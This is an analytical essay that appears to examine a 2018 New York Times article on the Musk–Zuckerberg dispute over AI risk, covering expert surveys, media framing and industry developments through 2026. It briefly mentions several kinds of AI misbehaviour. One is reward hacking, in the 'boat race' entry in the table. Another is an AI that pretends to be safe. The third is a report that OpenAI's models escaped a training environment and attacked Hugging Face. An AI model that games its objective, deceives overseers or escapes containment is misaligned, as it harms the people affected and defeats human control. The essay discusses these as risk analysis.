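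Results also vary with the group surveyed and the question asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of about 6,300 people took part. In another 2022 study, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

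Critics have also questioned who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that a machine better than people at everything would eventually exist. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not reply to her invitation, and suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Others pointed out that some of the funding came from organizations that had backed campaigns about existential risk.

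Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for the question in the table, but it does not apply to the separate questions about extinction, which contained no such assumption and had medians at least as high. Mitchell was partly right about seniority, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to respond. But among those who did respond, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

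In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, makes her best case against selection bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have led them to take part, and their median was also 5%.

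Still, about 85% of the researchers she contacted never answered. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 8%, or roughly 1,560 respondents out of about 18,460 working addresses. That assumption is absurdly pessimistic, but it gives the only figure that doesn't depend on guessing what the people who didn't answer think.

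Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The last of the surveys, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), suggests that many respondents could not have said how either. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey tested 111 people on how well they knew the arguments, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Much of Bostrom's case depends on this idea.

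In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought that general-purpose AI was too far away to worry about. People who knew the safety literature better tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His evidence for this is weak, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

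Field also had participants read a short passage, sometimes an argument for concern by Russell or another writer, and their opinions hardly changed. The reading would probably have changed more minds if ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, though a few minutes with one excerpt is a weak test. The 77% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the response rate was about 10% and Field had sent the survey to fellows of an AI safety program. But the academics in his sample agreed with that statement about as strongly as the whole group did.

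### AlphaGo and the pace of progress

If the real disagreement was about timing, it matters how well researchers can judge the pace of their own field. Metz questioned this just before describing the Palm Springs debate. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, five games to none. Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, and even leading researchers had expected a machine to need another decade to play at this level. Two weeks before the announcement, LeCun had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. A few months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom Metz called the best player of the last decade.

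Readers reached Etzioni's confidence about the limits of AI just after seeing experts underestimate it. DeepMind had played the match against Fan Hui several months before announcing it, so LeCun was wrong about something that had already happened at a competitor's laboratory. This is arguably more worrying than a bad forecast, because it means that a leading researcher may not know how far the field has already come.

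AlphaGo is also only one case, and researchers often err in the other direction. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, respondents in 2023 expected 15 to take longer than respondents in 2016 had. Small changes of wording also move the dates by decades. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same thing.

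Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory built AlphaGo, told Metz that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. The threat had not arrived, he said, but people should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. He roughly agreed with Etzioni about the timing but reached the same conclusion as Russell. As the head of a leading AI laboratory, he is also a counterexample to Etzioni's claim about who worries, though Metz did not make that comparison. However, his advice suited a company that wanted to keep building, since he called for preparation rather than delay.

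The weak point of this plan was how long the calm would last. Metz wrote that superintelligence "seems decades away", but in mathematics, at least, AI has moved much faster than researchers expected. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents in 2023 thought that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The result does not strictly meet the survey's milestone, which required the AI to work without further human input, because Alpöge guided Claude through part of the proof. Even so, AI came close to the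 milestone about 24 years earlier than the survey forecast.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense takes more than mathematics, though, and AI models still fall short of professional standards on some ordinary research work. Metz's "decades away" may therefore still prove correct, and so may the AAAI fellows, none of whom expected superintelligence by March 2026. Only six of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's survey chose the next period, which runs until 2041. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Zuckerberg's company, now expects superintelligence soon (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He has an interest in making his industry sound powerful, but he also wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. If Muehlhauser was right in 2014 that preparation would take several decades, even a date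 near 2041 would leave little time to spare.

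## How did the article frame the danger, and did the frame hold?

Metz gave readers no survey figures and very little of Bostrom's reasoning, so how serious the danger seemed depended heavily on how he told the story. Journalism scholars call this the frame, the way a story selects and arranges facts so that readers see an issue as one kind of problem rather than another.

Metz framed the danger mainly as a feud. The article opens with the dinner, and the online headline begins with the two men's names. The subheading is less personal and says the whole technology industry is finding out how AI can have effects nobody planned. It also says the two men disagree about "something that doesn't exist yet". That was true of superintelligence in 2018, but the wording makes the worry look premature, even though a warning meant to prevent something has to come before it exists.

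### Killer robots

The phrase "killer robots" appears in both the online and print headlines but not in the article itself. In arms control, it usually means autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Musk feared superintelligence, which would not need a robot body or a gun. Only one sentence in the article fits the arms-control sense of the headline, a remark that a new breed of autonomous weapons "can't be far away". Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the phrase may not be Metz's own, but his reference to *The Terminator* near the top of the article evokes a similar image.

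Keiran Harris had complained about such headlines a year earlier, after the public exchange of July 2017, in the Quillette article *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously*. He wrote that serious thinkers such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates "are never talking about cartoonish killer robots", and that they feared AI would be as indifferent to humans as people are to a mosquito. Harris also saw a military danger, that a state might attack a rival on the verge of building superintelligence, but he thought jokes about robots drew attention away from it.

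"Never" is too strong, though. That same month, Musk spoke to the governors about robots killing people in the street. He seems to have wanted an image vivid enough to alarm people, and it is hard to blame headline writers for using it.

Metz's words for people who warn about AI are also confusing. He called them "Cassandras", after the woman in Greek myth whose correct predictions of disaster nobody believed. Later he called Musk's warnings a "Chicken Little routine", after the bird in the folk tale who wrongly thinks the sky is falling. The two comparisons conflict if taken literally, but he probably just wanted colorful words for a worrier. He also wrote that "some would argue" Bostrom's influence was "fear-mongering", without naming anyone who had argued it.

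### The Pentagon contract

Just after describing superintelligence, which "still feels like science fiction", Metz wrote that the fight over AI had spread across the technology industry. His first example was a petition by more than 4,000 Google employees against a $9 million AI contract with the Pentagon. Google executives had said the week before that they would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. He then discussed China's plan to spend billions on AI, the Pentagon's search for help from technology companies, and autonomous weapons.

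People who protest against a military contract usually object to what others will do with a machine they control. Bostrom worries about a machine that nobody can stop, whatever its makers wanted it for. Google could refuse every military contract and still build such a machine, and an army could use autonomous weapons that have very little intelligence. Metz did not say what Google's software would do for the Pentagon, so readers could not tell how close it came to either danger.

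The two dangers are connected because military competition can make developers hurry, as Sam Harris argued in Palm Springs. DeepMind's founders had worried about both when they sold their company. But Metz didn't explain the connection, and readers could easily have concluded that 4,000 Google employees agreed with Musk.

### How the ending favors Musk

For most of the article, Musk looks inconsistent or alarmist, until Metz turns to Zuckerberg's two days of testimony before Congress in April 2018, about data privacy and about misinformation on Facebook before the 2016 election. Zuckerberg planned to fix some of Facebook's problems with more AI, but he admitted that many AI systems there "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

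Metz then wrote that scientists and "tech bigwigs" might mock Musk, but "they seem to be moving toward his point of view". As evidence, he described a group at Google studying how to fool computers into seeing things that are not there. He also cited the new safety groups at DeepMind and OpenAI, and researchers' warnings that AI-generated images and video would make it harder for people to trust what they see online.

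The strength of this evidence depends on which of Musk's views it is meant to support. All of it supports the modest view that companies should consider a technology's consequences before releasing it, but much less of it supports the view that machines could turn on people, because the article's examples involve very different kinds of harm.

| Danger in the article | Who or what would do the harm |
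|---|---|
| Google's Pentagon contract | People using AI in war |
| Misinformation on Facebook | People exploiting a product its makers had not understood |
| Fooled image systems | A machine making a mistake, perhaps because someone tricked it |
| Realistic fake video | People deceiving other people |
| The boat race | A machine pursuing a badly chosen score |
| Superintelligence | A machine pursuing its goal when nobody can stop it |

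Zuckerberg's admission is more relevant than the fake video. If people cannot tell how a system reaches its decisions, they cannot easily check what goal it is pursuing, so a machine that only pretends to be safe would be harder to detect. But he was talking about the software Facebook already had and conceded nothing about superintelligence.

### What readers gained and lost

The Facebook material is probably the best part of the framing. Facebook had not set out to spread misinformation, and Metz wrote that the company recognized it had been "slow to understand what was going on". Anyone who had followed that story could see, without knowing anything about AI, how the makers of a technology might lose track of what it was doing, which is a useful first step toward Bostrom's argument. The feud also gave people who would never open a philosophy book a reason to read about superintelligence.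 Metz embarrassed both men rather than simply picking a winner.

The drawback of framing the danger as a feud is that it leads readers to ask which man to believe. Metz spent several paragraphs on whether Musk was a credible messenger, but Musk could be a hypocrite and still be right that machines with badly chosen goals are dangerous. Metz never quoted Bostrom, who had made that argument in detail. Bart Selman, who sat on the Asilomar panel, got two sentences, in which he said that AI systems are very powerful and that "we cannot understand their impact". Selman was the kind of worried AI researcher that Etzioni said was rare, but Metz did not point this out.

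The Times had framed the danger differently in a 2009 article about computer scientists who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control (quoted in Fast and Horvitz, 2017, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*). That frame was less dramatic than a dinner between billionaires, but readers learned from it that some of the people who built AI were worried.

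### How the article compares with other coverage

Fast and Horvitz examined more than 3 million Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism and to mark particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s to recent years.

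Fear of losing control of AI was still rare in the Times, with 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. The count is rough because one rater's vote was enough to mark a paragraph. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on military uses of AI, about one in five labels was wrong. Still, Metz gave prominent space to a subject the Times had seldom covered. Fast and Horvitz also counted military uses separately from loss of control, a distinction lost in the phrase "killer robots".

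In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on government documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union. He argued that many of the warnings came from "expanding experts", people with real authority in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI, and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Musk, Hawking and Gates, who all appear in Metz's article, fit this description. But Metz also quoted Selman, Brooks, Etzioni and Hassabis, who all worked on AI. His article therefore included more AI experts than Galanos's account of the period would suggest, although its headline named only Zuckerberg and Musk.

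Metz's framing of AI mattered beyond this article. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier count in which he wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI in four American and British outlets over 11 years, or about one in fifteen.

Their own study covers the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, so it excludes the Times. Software labeled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Danger-related labels also rose as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%. This is a fairer measure because articles mentioned AI more often after the release, which gave each one more chances to contain a danger-related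 label.

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague threats roughly doubled. Metz's brief warning about fake video therefore matched later coverage better than his headline did.

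Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found a similar emphasis in 12,385 articles on the harms of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms into seven categories. In the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse. Only 20.0% covered unsafe or failing AI systems, a category that ranges from weak safeguards in chatbots to human extinction, so the share about superintelligence must be smaller. Within this category, left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that work badly, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. Metz's article had covered both worries. The sample has a large gap, though, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles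 they had selected, partly because of paywalls.

### Reactions in 2018

The few recorded reactions to the article are slight. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, listed it among its press mentions. Kumar (2018) quoted the subheading without comment in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*.

In an email to Dave Farber's mailing list, Interesting People, Berninger (2018, *NYTimes*) objected that the Times "pretends" Musk and Zuckerberg represent the two sides of the debate. In his view, both promoted the idea that computers would surpass people, and the real question was whether that would ever happen. He added that the only superintelligence on display was the two men's ability to sell stock. Orban (2018, *Re NYTimes*) replied on the list the same day that if the worriers were wrong, everyone could rejoice, and if they were right, helping them might save the human race. Orban's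 argument leaves out the harm Zuckerberg had in mind, the delay of useful products.

Berninger had a point, because the sharpest disagreement in the article is between Harris and the two scientists in Palm Springs, and neither billionaire took part in it. Berninger gave no evidence that Zuckerberg expected machines to surpass people, but Zuckerberg himself provided some seven years later.

### What the two men did next

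In June 2025 Meta announced a laboratory dedicated to superintelligence, built around a $14.3 billion investment in, and partnership with, Alexandr Wang's start-up, Scale AI. Metz reported in The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* (2025) that Meta was offering some researchers as much as $100 million, partly because Zuckerberg was worried about falling behind.

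Metz wrote the explainer as a series of short questions and answers, and left out the feud, the killer robots and Musk. He warned that "superintelligence" was loosely defined, and one researcher told him that such terms had become "a branding thing". The explainer is calmer and in some ways clearer than the 2018 article, but it contains even less about danger. Metz noted in one sentence that Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist at OpenAI, is among those who think powerful AI could harm humanity. He did not mention that Zuckerberg had once called such fears irresponsible. He did report signs that progress in AI might be slowing.

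Musk kept warning about AI while continuing to build it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for laboratories to observe a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

Musk did much the same in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Amodei feared AI systems able to improve themselves would exceed companies' ability to control them. Musk's entire comment was "Dario is right", which became the title of Brewster's (2026) report. Three days later Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

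This looks a lot like what Musk did in 2014, when he told Zuckerberg's guests that AI was dangerous and then asked LeCun for the names of researchers. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can want every company to slow down together and see no use in slowing down alone. But a company trying to catch up also gains if the leaders pause, so Musk's support for a pause is weak evidence of what he believes.

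Zuckerberg answered Amodei's proposal on 15 September. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to make AI do what people ask, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also cited "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe, without asking anyone else to wait. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepted that a company might pause over safety concerns, but he opposed a slowdown across the industry.

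The argument from customers is sound for faults that customers can see, but it is much weaker for a system that behaves well until it is powerful, or for harm to people who never bought it. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer, they had escaped from a training environment, so there was no customer to complain. Liability helps in such cases, but no court could collect full damages for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. A company also loses less by delaying a shopping assistant than by falling behind while a competitor's AI improves itself. Amodei wanted companies and governments to plan together for that kind of race. Zuckerberg replied that companies should use most of their computing power to serve people and not race toward self-improving AI. That would help if every company did it, but he offered no way to make sure that they would.

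The two men still took the sides Metz had described on whether to slow down, but the substance of their disagreement had changed. In 2017 Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who imagined doomsday. By 2026 he was building superintelligence and treated misalignment as a real problem that companies had good reason to fix.

Zuckerberg had even come close to Musk's old idea that AI should be open to everyone. In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay that called for sharing AI with "as many people and businesses as possible", according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) quotes him as saying that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone at once.

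Musk and Zuckerberg were also no longer the obvious pair to put in a headline. The opinion article *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) contrasts Zuckerberg with three executives who wanted to slow down, only one of whom is Musk. On the day Zuckerberg replied to the proposal, Amodei argued for a slowdown at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, later took the stage and said that companies with safe products should "run as fast as they can".
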